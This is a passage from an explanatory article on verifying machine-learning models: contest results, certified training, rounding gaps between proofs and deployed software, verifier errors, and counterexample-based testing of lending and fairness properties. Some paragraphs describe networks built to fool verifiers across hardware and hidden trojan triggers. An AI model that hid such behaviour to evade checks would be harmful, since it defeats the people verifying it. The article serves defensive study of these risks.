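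| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network was not difficult to verify, probably because the permitted changes were small enough to keep most units in one case. Some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but the tool could not answer more than a third of their questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer test sets and had already removed questions that simple bound propagation could prove.

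### The 2026 contest

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from the eight teams Brix and colleagues list for 2024. The main track had 24 test sets with 3,373 questions about networks ranging from roughly 100 parameters to 138 million. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The best tool on each test set received 100 points and the others received points in proportion to their results, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

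| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner settled 94% of the questions, but a user with a new network shouldn't expect the same rate. Test sets entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for them, which probably favours problems that the tools can handle. Almost a third of the questions came from one test set about tiny text classifiers, and the winner settled all of those. Without that set, the winner's rate falls to 91%.

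SuperSimple shows how much relaxations can prove without splitting. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and stops if that fails. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's limits in the training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each example. A basic form of certified training works like this:

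1. Draw a box around a training image, containing all permitted changes.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find the lowest score the right answer could get and the highest score each wrong answer could get.
3. Calculate the loss as if the network had produced those worst-case scores.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Networks that make the same decisions can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The small network above approves an applicant if y is at most 0.6, and interval arithmetic fails to prove this because its limit is 1. Now consider

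y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)

This network approves the same applicants. A ReLU unit never outputs less than 0, so y can't exceed 0.5, and interval arithmetic proves the property immediately. Certified training pushes a network towards weights like these.

The contest included networks trained this way to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Their training method, MTL-IBP, combines the interval loss with the loss on altered images found by an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. The radius is the largest permitted change to each colour value, so a radius of 2/255 allows a change of up to two brightness levels.

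| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

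The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network, and 4.99% of the 60,000 checks timed out. These timeouts may make the wide network at 2/255 look less robust than it is. If it were robust on all of its undecided images, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. We can't tell which network is more robust without a better verifier.

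The contest used 60 of these checks, chosen to include many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33.

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training lowers accuracy. Part of the loss probably comes from robustness itself. Suppose an applicant with an income of 29.5 would default and an otherwise identical one with 30.5 would repay. A model robust to income changes of 1 must treat them alike, so it gets one wrong. A larger radius creates more such conflicts, which fits the fall from 83.54% to 57.19%.

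The rest of the lost accuracy probably comes from loose bounds. Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate the possible error in a calculation, and training then penalises the network for errors it would never make. The network learns to avoid such calculations even when they would improve its predictions. A more precise verifier could reduce this part of the loss, but not the part that comes from robustness itself.

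### Changes that matter in practice

A proof at radius 2/255 covers every way of changing each colour value by up to two brightness levels. Most of these changes are faint noise that no camera would produce. The proof doesn't cover moving a photograph one pixel to the left, which hardly anyone would notice, because that can change a value from 0 to 255 at the edge of a dark object.

Ideally, a property would cover exactly the inputs that a network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that researchers usually lack a precise mathematical definition of those inputs, so they settle for small regions around known examples.

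Some contest test sets use more realistic changes to the input. In one, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises all of them. Six tools settled all 72 questions. However, each proof covers only the versions that the second network can generate, which may not include every kind of slant.

Another test set, MetaRoom, concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs. But the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot that drives around a room needs the same guarantee over distances many thousands of times larger.

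### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention layers then compare the tokens by multiplying numbers from their embeddings, and the results determine how much each token influences the others. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) points out that attention creates a difficulty ordinary networks don't have, because it multiplies and divides quantities that can both vary.

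A verifier can split a ReLU unit into two cases, each of which is exactly linear. But a product of two varying numbers remains nonlinear however finely the verifier divides their ranges, so each split tightens the bounds on the product without making them exact.

Some models in these tests are small. The contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of the 200 test questions, which allowed changes of one brightness level. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the alpha-beta-CROWN team had removed most images with counterexamples when it built the test set, so the set is unlikely to reveal whether a tool wrongly reports proofs.

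Researchers have also tried verifying GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's predicted next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified this for 40% of 50 samples, checking against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A change this small would almost certainly not turn one word into another.

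The result is also not a strict proof. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples but gave some wrong certificates. A factor of 2 gave none in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model, but this doesn't prove that the factor is always large enough.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow more realistic changes to GPT-2's input by replacing words with synonyms. For each word, they enclose the embeddings of all its synonyms in one region, so they don't have to list every combination. Their proofs limit how far parts of the model can differ from simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them, but don't concern the model's output.

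Each proof also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff couldn't carry the limits through the whole model, so they built the region for each layer from sample inputs. To join these proofs, they would have to show that every output of one layer lies inside the region assumed for the next. At layer 6, the assumed region was about five times too small.

GPT-2 is often not robust to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a better verifier would not make the model robust in those cases.

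Some researchers check what a language model can write instead of how it reacts to changed inputs. *Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, a tool that systematically explores the texts a model can generate and checks them against a constraint. The constraint must be one that stays broken however the text continues, such as a ban on certain words, so that BEAVER can discard every continuation of a text that breaks it.

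### Will verifiers catch up?

Progress in verifying the collision-avoidance networks is the best reason for optimism. In 2017, one proof about them took Reluplex about 50 hours, and other attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within 116 seconds per question. Faster hardware and better methods both contributed.

Researchers are also working on the memory problem. Bound propagation normally has to fit a network's weights and relaxations on a single graphics processor, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread them over several in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Duong and colleagues verify a network in parts in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. They report solving nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools, in tests with seven networks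 and 140 properties. NeuralSAT's developers have also begun work on larger language models with a method called ZonoGPT. Vibecheck, which came second in the contest, took two researchers and an AI coding tool only two months to build.

In the worst case, doubling the available computing power may let a verifier handle only one more undecided unit, while developers can make their networks many times larger. The problem is worse for text because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs may have to try all of them.

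That limit doesn't apply to verifiers that analyse a model's weights, as bound propagation does. The paper also suggests that verification could work if the permitted inputs follow a pattern that a verifier can handle as a whole, such as a fixed form with a few blanks. But it argues against simply forcing a model to react weakly to every small change, because attention has to respond sharply to particular tokens to work.

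Progress seems likely to continue for networks with few inputs and clearly stated properties, which could include many that lenders use. Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem for language models, because someone would still have to define which rewordings of a sentence keep its meaning and then train a model that responds to all of them in the same way.

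## Does a proof about the model hold for the software that runs?

A proof about a model doesn't automatically hold for the software that runs it. Most verifiers prove properties of an exact mathematical function, but computers round most of the numbers they calculate. These rounding errors are tiny, so they normally matter only for applicants very close to a decision threshold. But someone can deliberately build a model in which they matter much more. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and several gave wrong answers in the 2026 contest.

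### How rounding can change a decision

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits in double precision and 7 in single precision. After each calculation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

Suppose three trees contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to an applicant's total, and a bank approves totals above 0.6. The exact total is 0.6, so the bank should refuse. In double precision, the decision depends on the order of the additions:

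- 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. The software approves the applicant.
- 0.3 + 0.2 gives 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives 0.6. The software refuses the applicant.

Programmers often don't control the order in which a computer adds numbers. A graphics processor, for example, splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, the order can depend on the hardware, the software libraries and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

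The order of arithmetic operations can change between runs, so a bank could approve an applicant on one run and refuse the same applicant on another. A model that doesn't use sex as an input could then give different decisions to a man and an otherwise identical woman.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between a model and its software the implementation gap. Szász and colleagues use this gap to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its output bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed software could produce.

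Carefully designed verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. For the three trees, this gives a range from 0.6 to 0.6000000000000001 in either order of addition. The range includes both of the software's answers, so the verifier wouldn't wrongly prove that the bank always refuses this applicant.

But Szász and colleagues prove that this method can fail for other sums, because limits calculated by adding in one order can miss an output the software gets by adding in another. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, since the deployed software still rounds. The method works if the software always adds in the same order and the verifier copies that order, along with the software's precision and rounding rules.

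Researchers misled all eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, using networks designed to behave differently on different computer systems. With the same weights, one network recognised 98% of handwritten digits on some systems and 0.11% on others.

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, certified a network as robust, even though a permitted change to the image altered the running network's answer. They had searched for images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so we can't infer from their results how often such errors occur by chance.

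A lender that trains its own model therefore mainly has to worry about borderline cases. The risk is greater if it buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier could hide behaviour that appears only on the lender's computers.

### Leaving room for rounding

For a tree ensemble, a small safety margin is enough. When a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

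(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error in one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 100 trees with leaf values between −1 and 1, the limit is about 0.0006. If a verifier proves that the total stays above 0.001 for every application near a given one, rounding in the sum can't turn any of those approvals into a refusal.

This assumes that the software sends each application to the same leaves as the verifier does. Storing a number can round it, although comparing two numbers does not. In single precision, an income of 29.9999999 is stored as exactly 30, which is enough to change the loan tree's decision. This is the only rounding problem a single tree can have, because it has no sum to round.

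A suitable margin is harder to find for a neural network because later layers can magnify errors from earlier ones. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc changes to a verifier's settings can't fix the problem, so the margin would have to come from a proven limit on the error.

SENSPB, the tree-ensemble verifier described earlier, deliberately rounds leaf values in the direction that favours a violation. Suppose two trees contribute 0.26 and 0.31, the precision factor is 20, and a violation requires a total of at least 0.62 for one applicant. Multiplying by 20 gives 5.2 and 6.2, which SENSPB rounds up to 6 and 7. The solver therefore uses a total of 13/20, or 0.65, which meets the 0.62 threshold even though the true total is 0.57.

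SENSPB may report a pair of applicants whose model outputs differ by slightly less than the required gap, but its proofs still hold for the original leaf values. A lender can check a reported pair by running the model on both applicants.

### Verifying what the computer calculates

A more direct remedy is to verify the program itself, including its actual order of additions and every rounding step. This approach uses general software verifiers, which can already reason about floating-point arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) developed NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of test problems for this approach.

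Floating-point rounding is difficult to account for in large networks. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that nobody had applied methods for analysing floating-point programs to networks with millions of operations. Constraint solvers could in principle model the rounding exactly, but network verifiers used approximate arithmetic because it was faster.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also reorder additions if its settings allow it. The strongest proof would therefore be about the compiled program. AI is making such proofs easier to produce for ordinary software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Those proofs were not about neural networks.

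Another remedy is quantisation, which replaces a model's numbers with coarser ones, often whole numbers. If the three trees contribute 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 6, the total is exactly 6 whatever order they are added in. A lender could multiply all its leaf values by 10,000, round them once and use the whole numbers in both the verifier and the deployed software. The rounded ensemble is a new model, so the lender would have to check its accuracy and prove its properties separately.

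In a quantised neural network, the software may still have to shorten results between layers, but it can do so by a fixed rule with a known maximum error. Szász and colleagues consider this a possible route to practically sound verification.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated conditions. If a property covered incomes up to 200, for example, a tool might get credit for a counterexample with an income just above 200. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and the contest could accept both answers.

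Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output also met the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample counted as correct. If the output missed them by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers couldn't use the counterexample to penalise another tool for claiming a proof.

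Suppose a counterexample needs an output of at least 0.6 and the network gives 0.59995. The tool that found it may have rounded slightly differently and got 0.6. The organisers acknowledge that their own run also rounds, so a case this close could change class on another system.

These are the numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples among the main track's 3,373 questions:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing |
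|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer attributes the invalid counterexamples behind its high total to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output, and has since fixed the bug. False proofs are more dangerous than invalid counterexamples because they are harder to detect, and these totals don't show how many of the errors were false proofs.

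The contest can also miss false proofs, because it accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox reports a proof when the range of outputs it finds by sampling and searching contains no violation, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 questions about image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs and no other tool proved more than eight, so at least one of its proofs may be false.

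### Hiding known violations

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers claim to have proved properties that are false. It has 60 questions about two networks, and its designers planted counterexamples in some of them that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier claims a proof for a question with a planted counterexample, the designers know the claim is wrong, even if every other tool also missed the counterexample.

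The contest included SoundnessBench in 2026, but its organisers say only that they will explore using known answers to judge tools in future. A test with known answers can expose an unsound verifier, but a verifier that passes may still be unsound, for example because of a bug that affects only a type of layer that these two simple networks don't contain.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, used mathematics to construct test questions with known answers. They found a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers.

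### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, the contest's runner-up, doesn't appear in the table of errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people create by telling an AI what they want, often without reading all the code. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and other known methods with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new.

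The contest results don't suggest that a verifier written this way is less trustworthy than one written by specialists. They list no errors for Vibecheck, while several established tools made errors. One of these, nnenum, an older verifier also developed by Wehbe, Bak and a colleague, had 58 errors.

Still, a clean record in the contest is limited evidence. Vibecheck claimed 1,947 proofs in the main track, and a false one would have gone unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample. Many of the test sets had also appeared in earlier years, so developers could tune their tools to them. If AI lets two people write a strong verifier in two months, users will probably have more verifiers to choose from, including some whose code nobody has fully read. Users will then have more need to check each proof without trusting the program that produced it.

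### Proofs that a small program can check

Some verifiers can write out their reasoning as a certificate for a separate, much simpler program to check. The earlier network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

shows how this works. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of its two units. To prove that y is at most 0.6, we assume that some x gives y > 0.6 and look for a contradiction:

- If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. Since y = h₁ − h₂, y is at most 0, which contradicts y > 0.6.
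- If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Adding this inequality to y > 0.6 gives y + h₂ > x + 0.1. But y + h₂ = h₁ = x, so this means 0 > 0.1, which is impossible.

The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them. Here, multiplying by 1 is enough. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the additions using exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a correct checker will reject a false proof even if a bug in the search produced it.

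The solver Marabou can produce such certificates. The checker may also have bugs, but it is much simpler than the verifier, so people can more easily inspect it or prove it correct. The first checker for Marabou had no such proof.

Certificates can be very long because they need multipliers for every case in the proof, and β-CROWN examined about half a million cases on average in one experiment described earlier. alabsystems' *ny*, a newer verifier, produces certificates in exact fractions, but only for some of its proofs. Ladner and colleagues say the contest's long-term goal is to require a checkable proof whenever a tool claims that no counterexample exists.

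A certificate protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it covers rounding in the deployed software only if the inequalities describe that rounding too.

### The rest of the software

A bank's software usually changes the data in an application before passing it to the model. For example, it might divide income by 200, so that an income of 30 becomes 0.15. If a later version divides by 250, 0.15 represents an income of 37.5. A proof about inputs below 0.15 is still correct, but it now applies to applicants with incomes below 37.5 rather than below 30.

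Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives a similar example in which a network helps keep a car on the road in a crosswind. Position readings between −3.25 and 3.25 become numbers between 0.09375 and 0.90625 before they reach the network. Daggitt splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that the car stays on the road with *any* network that satisfies a certain inequality, as long as sensor errors and changes in the wind stay within stated limits. In the second, a neural network verifier proves that the actual network satisfies the inequality. The first part can remain valid when engineers retrain the network, but they have to repeat the second.

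They also need to know when the network has changed. Daggitt lists this as one of the main challenges in combining the two parts, because someone can replace the network's file while the old proof stays in place. A simple safeguard is to store a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, alongside the proof. The bank's software can recalculate the hash each time it loads the network and run it only if the hashes match.

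## How can the counterexample from a failed proof serve as a test?

Anyone with access to the model can run it on a counterexample. If the model actually breaks the property on that input, or pair of inputs, the developers have a failing test they can rerun on every later version. Researchers also use counterexamples to test models that no verifier can handle. They search for violations in a simpler copy of the model, then try the same inputs on the original.

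### Three ways a proof can fail

Suppose a lender tries to prove that a longer contract never reduces a loan, and the verifier returns two applicants instead of a proof. The lender runs both through the real model. If the applicant with the longer contract gets the smaller loan, the pair confirms the violation and serves as a failing test.

If the real model treats the two applicants correctly, the counterexample is a false alarm. This happens when the solver analyses something slightly different from the model in use. For example, a mixed-integer solver can find false solutions while it lets a ReLU unit's binary variable take fractional values. A false alarm doesn't prove that the property holds, because there may be a real violation elsewhere.

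The verifier may also run out of time without finding a counterexample. VERITAS, the tree-ensemble verifier of Devos and colleagues, can then return the best pair it has found so far, which the lender can try on the model. Its upper limit on the difference between two applicants' totals may be low enough to rule out large violations, though not small ones.

### Testing through a fitted tree

A verifier needs to read a model's trees or weights. But a lender that buys its credit scores from another company may only be able to send in applications and look at the answers. Sharma and Wehrheim designed a method for such cases, called verification-based testing:

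1. Generate applications, 90% of them at random and 10% from the training data, and record the model's decision on each.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce these decisions.
3. Use the solver Z3 to find pairs of applicants that violate the property in the tree.
4. Run these pairs through the real model, and keep any that violate the property there too.
5. If none does, add the applications on which the tree and the model disagreed to the tree's training data, and go back to step 2.

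The method stops when it confirms a violation, runs out of new pairs, or has tried about 1,000 of them.

Suppose the loan tree is a copy of this kind, fitted to a bank's real model. For two applicants with an income of 30, the tree gives a high loan to the one with a contract length of 9 and a medium loan to the one with a contract length of 10. If the real model does the same, the violation is real. If the real model gives both applicants a medium loan, the tree was wrong about the first applicant. The program then adds that applicant to the training data with the answer "medium" and fits a new tree.

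Every false alarm corrects the tree in this way, because the tree must have been wrong about at least one of the two applicants. If it had been right about both, the violation would have been real.

### Getting many tests from one violation

Fitting a new tree after every false alarm would be slow, so Sharma and Wehrheim collect many pairs first. Z3 might keep returning the same pair, so they change the query in two ways.

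One way to get more counterexamples is to forbid a value from the previous answer. If we add the condition that the first contract length isn't 9, Z3 returns a pair with 8, and if we forbid 8 as well, it returns 7. This produces plenty of tests, but they are all similar. In the loan tree, they all compare leaf B (short contract, income of 30 or more) with leaf C (long contract, income below 50).

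The other way is to reverse one of the conditions on an applicant's path through the tree. The applicant with the shorter contract reached leaf B because their contract length was below 10 and their income was at least 30. A new query could require an income below 30 instead, so that Z3 has to search other leaves. The loan tree allows four such queries, two for each applicant, and all four are unsatisfiable because B and C are the only leaves that conflict. In a bigger tree, these queries can find violations in different parts of the input space.

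On average, reversing conditions produced a higher share of confirmed violations for strong monotonicity, while forbidding values worked better for weak monotonicity. The weak version requires the two applicants to agree on all other attributes, which leaves fewer paths to explore.

### Results on 90 models

Sharma and Wehrheim tried the method on 90 models, trained with nine algorithms on ten data sets. They tested the models for weak group monotonicity. For the Adult census data, for example, this means that a prediction of high income should never change to low when age, working hours, capital gains or education increase.

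They compared the method with two kinds of random testing. Adaptive random testing chooses random pairs that are as different as possible from the pairs already tried. Property-based testing uses a general software-testing tool to generate inputs for a stated property. For each training method, the table shows in how many of the ten models each approach found a violation. The table leaves out three training methods, except in the last row.

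| Training method | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Neural network | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| LightGBM with monotone constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 90 models | 68 | 58 | 42 |

All these violations are real, because each approach runs its pairs on the model itself. Verification-based testing was also the fastest, even though it had to fit trees and call a solver.

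The LightGBM result is surprising because monotone constraints should rule out every violation. Sharma and Wehrheim don't trace the cause, but their result is a good reason to check constrained models independently. These violations were also hard to find. The program refitted its tree an average of 35 times for one of the two models and 18 times for the other, whereas 27 of the 90 models needed no refitting.

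Verification-based testing found no violation in nine models where random testing did. All nine were trained on two data sets that were hard to learn, and none was more than 62% accurate. Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the fitted trees generalised differently from the models and were therefore poor copies of them.

### A fitted tree without violations

For seven of the 90 models, Z3 found no violation in the first tree, so the method stopped at once. Z3 had proved that the tree was monotone, but not that the real model was.

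Suppose a model reduces loans for longer contracts only at incomes between 40 and 40.1. If random incomes range from 0 to 200, about one application in 2,000 falls in that band. A tree fitted to 1,000 applications will probably miss it, and Z3 will return "unsatisfiable". To extend the proof to the real model, we would have to show that the model and the tree never disagree in a way that matters, which would require a verifier for the model itself.

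### Testing other properties

*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to properties that users write themselves. To test attribute independence, for example, a user would require that any two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. MLCheck can also test relations between labels, such as the rule that anything labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal". It can also look for trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker.

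The copy can be a neural network instead of a tree. A network may imitate some models more closely, but it is harder for a solver to search. MLCheck runs every candidate counterexample on the real model, so a poor copy can waste tests or miss violations, but it can't make MLCheck report a violation that isn't there.

These tests can take a long time with a slow model, but we don't always need to run it on both applicants. If the applicant with the shorter contract gets no loan, the other can't get a smaller one, so the pair passes. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (2025) introduces LAZ, a tool that reorders model runs so that it can skip the slower ones. It found as many bugs as an earlier tool, NOMOS, and was a median of 33% faster.

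### Could the applicants exist?

A solver can return any values that satisfy its conditions, so the pair of applicants it finds may be implausible or even impossible. Developers could reasonably object that a failure on such a pair isn't worth fixing.

In an example from Varshney and colleagues, their solver found two people who differ only in sex but get different predictions from a tree ensemble trained on the Adult data. Both are 86 years old and work 99 hours a week without pay. The pair violates attribute independence, which covers every possible input, but it is weak evidence that the model treats any real person unfairly.

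MLCheck has an option that keeps each value within the range found in the training data. This excludes an income of minus 500, but not an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week, because the age and the hours are each within range and only the combination is implausible.

Varshney and colleagues therefore steer the search towards the training data. One of their methods favours common values. The thresholds in the ensemble divide each attribute into intervals, and the program calculates the share of training records in each interval. Let πⱼ(xⱼ) be the share for the interval that contains xⱼ. The solver looks for the violating pair x and x′ with the largest value of

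π₁(x₁) × … × πₙ(xₙ) × π₁(x′₁) × … × πₙ(x′ₙ)

A mixed-integer solver can't maximise this product directly, so the program adds the logarithms of the shares instead.

This method treats the attributes as independent, which can be misleading. Of the five customers in the bank's records, two have contract lengths below 10 and two have incomes of 30 or more. Multiplying the shares (40% × 40%) gives an estimate of 16% for customers with both, but none of the five has both.

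The other method looks for such gaps. Z3 finds boxes, defined by up to three attributes, that contain no training records, and the main solver has to avoid them. One such box for the bank's records is "contract length below 10 and income of 30 or more".

That box is leaf B, so avoiding it would hide the loan tree's contract-length violation. Five records are too few to show that nobody belongs in a box. Even with thousands of records, future applicants may fall into an empty box. If a search that avoids empty boxes finds no violation, it has proved the property only for applicants outside those boxes.

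Varshney and colleagues measured the distance from each violation to the nearest training record, ignoring the attributes that were allowed to change. These are the averages:

| Search | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.57 |
| Avoiding empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Favouring common values | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

With both methods, the solver found a closer violation than the unsteered search in about 86% of cases and a more distant one in about 12%. In the Adult example, the change is easy to see:

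| | No steering | Both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 86 | 46 |
| Hours worked per week | 99 | 50 |
| Employment | without pay | self-employed |
| Capital gain | 10,585 | 0 |
| Capital loss | 3,142 | 0 |
| Distance from data | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The second pair is much more believable, but both people are recorded as "husband" although one is a woman. As with the "male" and "female" columns in the bonus model, the fix is to let the two attributes change together, so that the solver compares a husband with a wife.

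### Keeping the pair as a regression test

Developers use regression tests to check that a change to their software hasn't broken something or brought back an old fault. The contract-length violation gives a simple one:

- Applicant 1 has an income of 30, no children and a contract length of 9.
- Applicant 2 is the same but has a contract length of 10.
- Applicant 2 must get at least as large a loan as applicant 1.

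The loan tree fails this test. A new version passes if it gives both applicants a medium loan or gives both a high one. The test only compares the two loans, so nobody has to decide which loan is right.

The bank should run the test on its complete software, starting from the application as a customer would submit it. The test then also covers rescaling and rounding, which a proof about the model alone leaves out.

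However, a model can pass this test by accident. Suppose the bank retrains the tree and the contract threshold moves from 10 to 11. Both applicants now have short contracts and get high loans, so the test passes. But the violation is still there, because increasing the contract length from 10 to 11 lowers the loan.

A better set of tests would use several incomes from 30 up to 50 and contract lengths further apart. An applicant with an income of 40 and a contract length of 5 would still get a larger loan than one with the same income and a contract length of 15, so this pair would reveal the problem. For a single tree, the bank can compare all the leaves again. Regression tests are more useful for models that take hours to verify or that no verifier can handle.

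### Retraining on counterexamples

Devos and colleagues suggest that developers could add counterexamples to the training data, but each one needs a correct answer. For the contract-length pair, the bank would have to decide whether both applicants should get a medium loan or both a high one. The correct answer is easier to choose for attribute independence, because we can take a real training record, change only the protected attributes and keep the recorded outcome.

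*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) retrains neural networks on counterexamples. For each record in a sample of the training data, a solver looks for values of the protected attributes that flip the network's decision, and chooses those that change its output most. The network then trains on both the original record and the altered one. The program looks for new counterexamples in every round, because the network may already handle the old ones correctly.

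The table shows the share of test records for which a change in the protected attributes could flip the decision:

| Data | Share before | Share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 29.8% | 17.7% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| Adult census | 89.4% | 15.3% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Law school | 41.2% | 7.6% | 82.7% | 85.0% |

Retraining greatly reduced the number of violations at little cost in accuracy, but it didn't eliminate them on any data set.

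FETA can also guarantee attribute independence by giving each applicant the network's majority decision across all combinations of protected values. If the network would approve an applicant under seven of ten combinations, everyone with the same unprotected values gets approved. Without retraining, this lowered accuracy on the Adult data from 81.6% to 73.2%. After retraining, accuracy with majority decisions was 79.5%.

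A simpler way to get the same guarantee is to train a network without the protected attributes. Mohammadi and colleagues found this less accurate on the law school data, at 74% compared with 84% for retraining plus majority decisions. But the comparison seems unfair, because they apparently trained the simpler network on only the 2% of the data they used for retraining, while they had already trained the other network on the full data.

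### Can a repair create new violations?

Fixing one violation can create another. Suppose the bank repairs the loan tree by giving high loans to applicants with long contracts and incomes from 30 up to 35. The regression test now passes, but for an applicant with a contract length of 12, raising income from 34 to 36 lowers the loan from high to medium. The tree is no longer monotone in income. After a repair, the bank therefore has to check every property again, including those it had already proved.

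Counterexample-guided repair builds this check into a loop. The program changes the model until it behaves correctly on all the counterexamples found so far, then runs a verifier. If the verifier finds another counterexample, the program adds it to the list and repeats. If the verifier finds none, it has proved the property for the repaired model.

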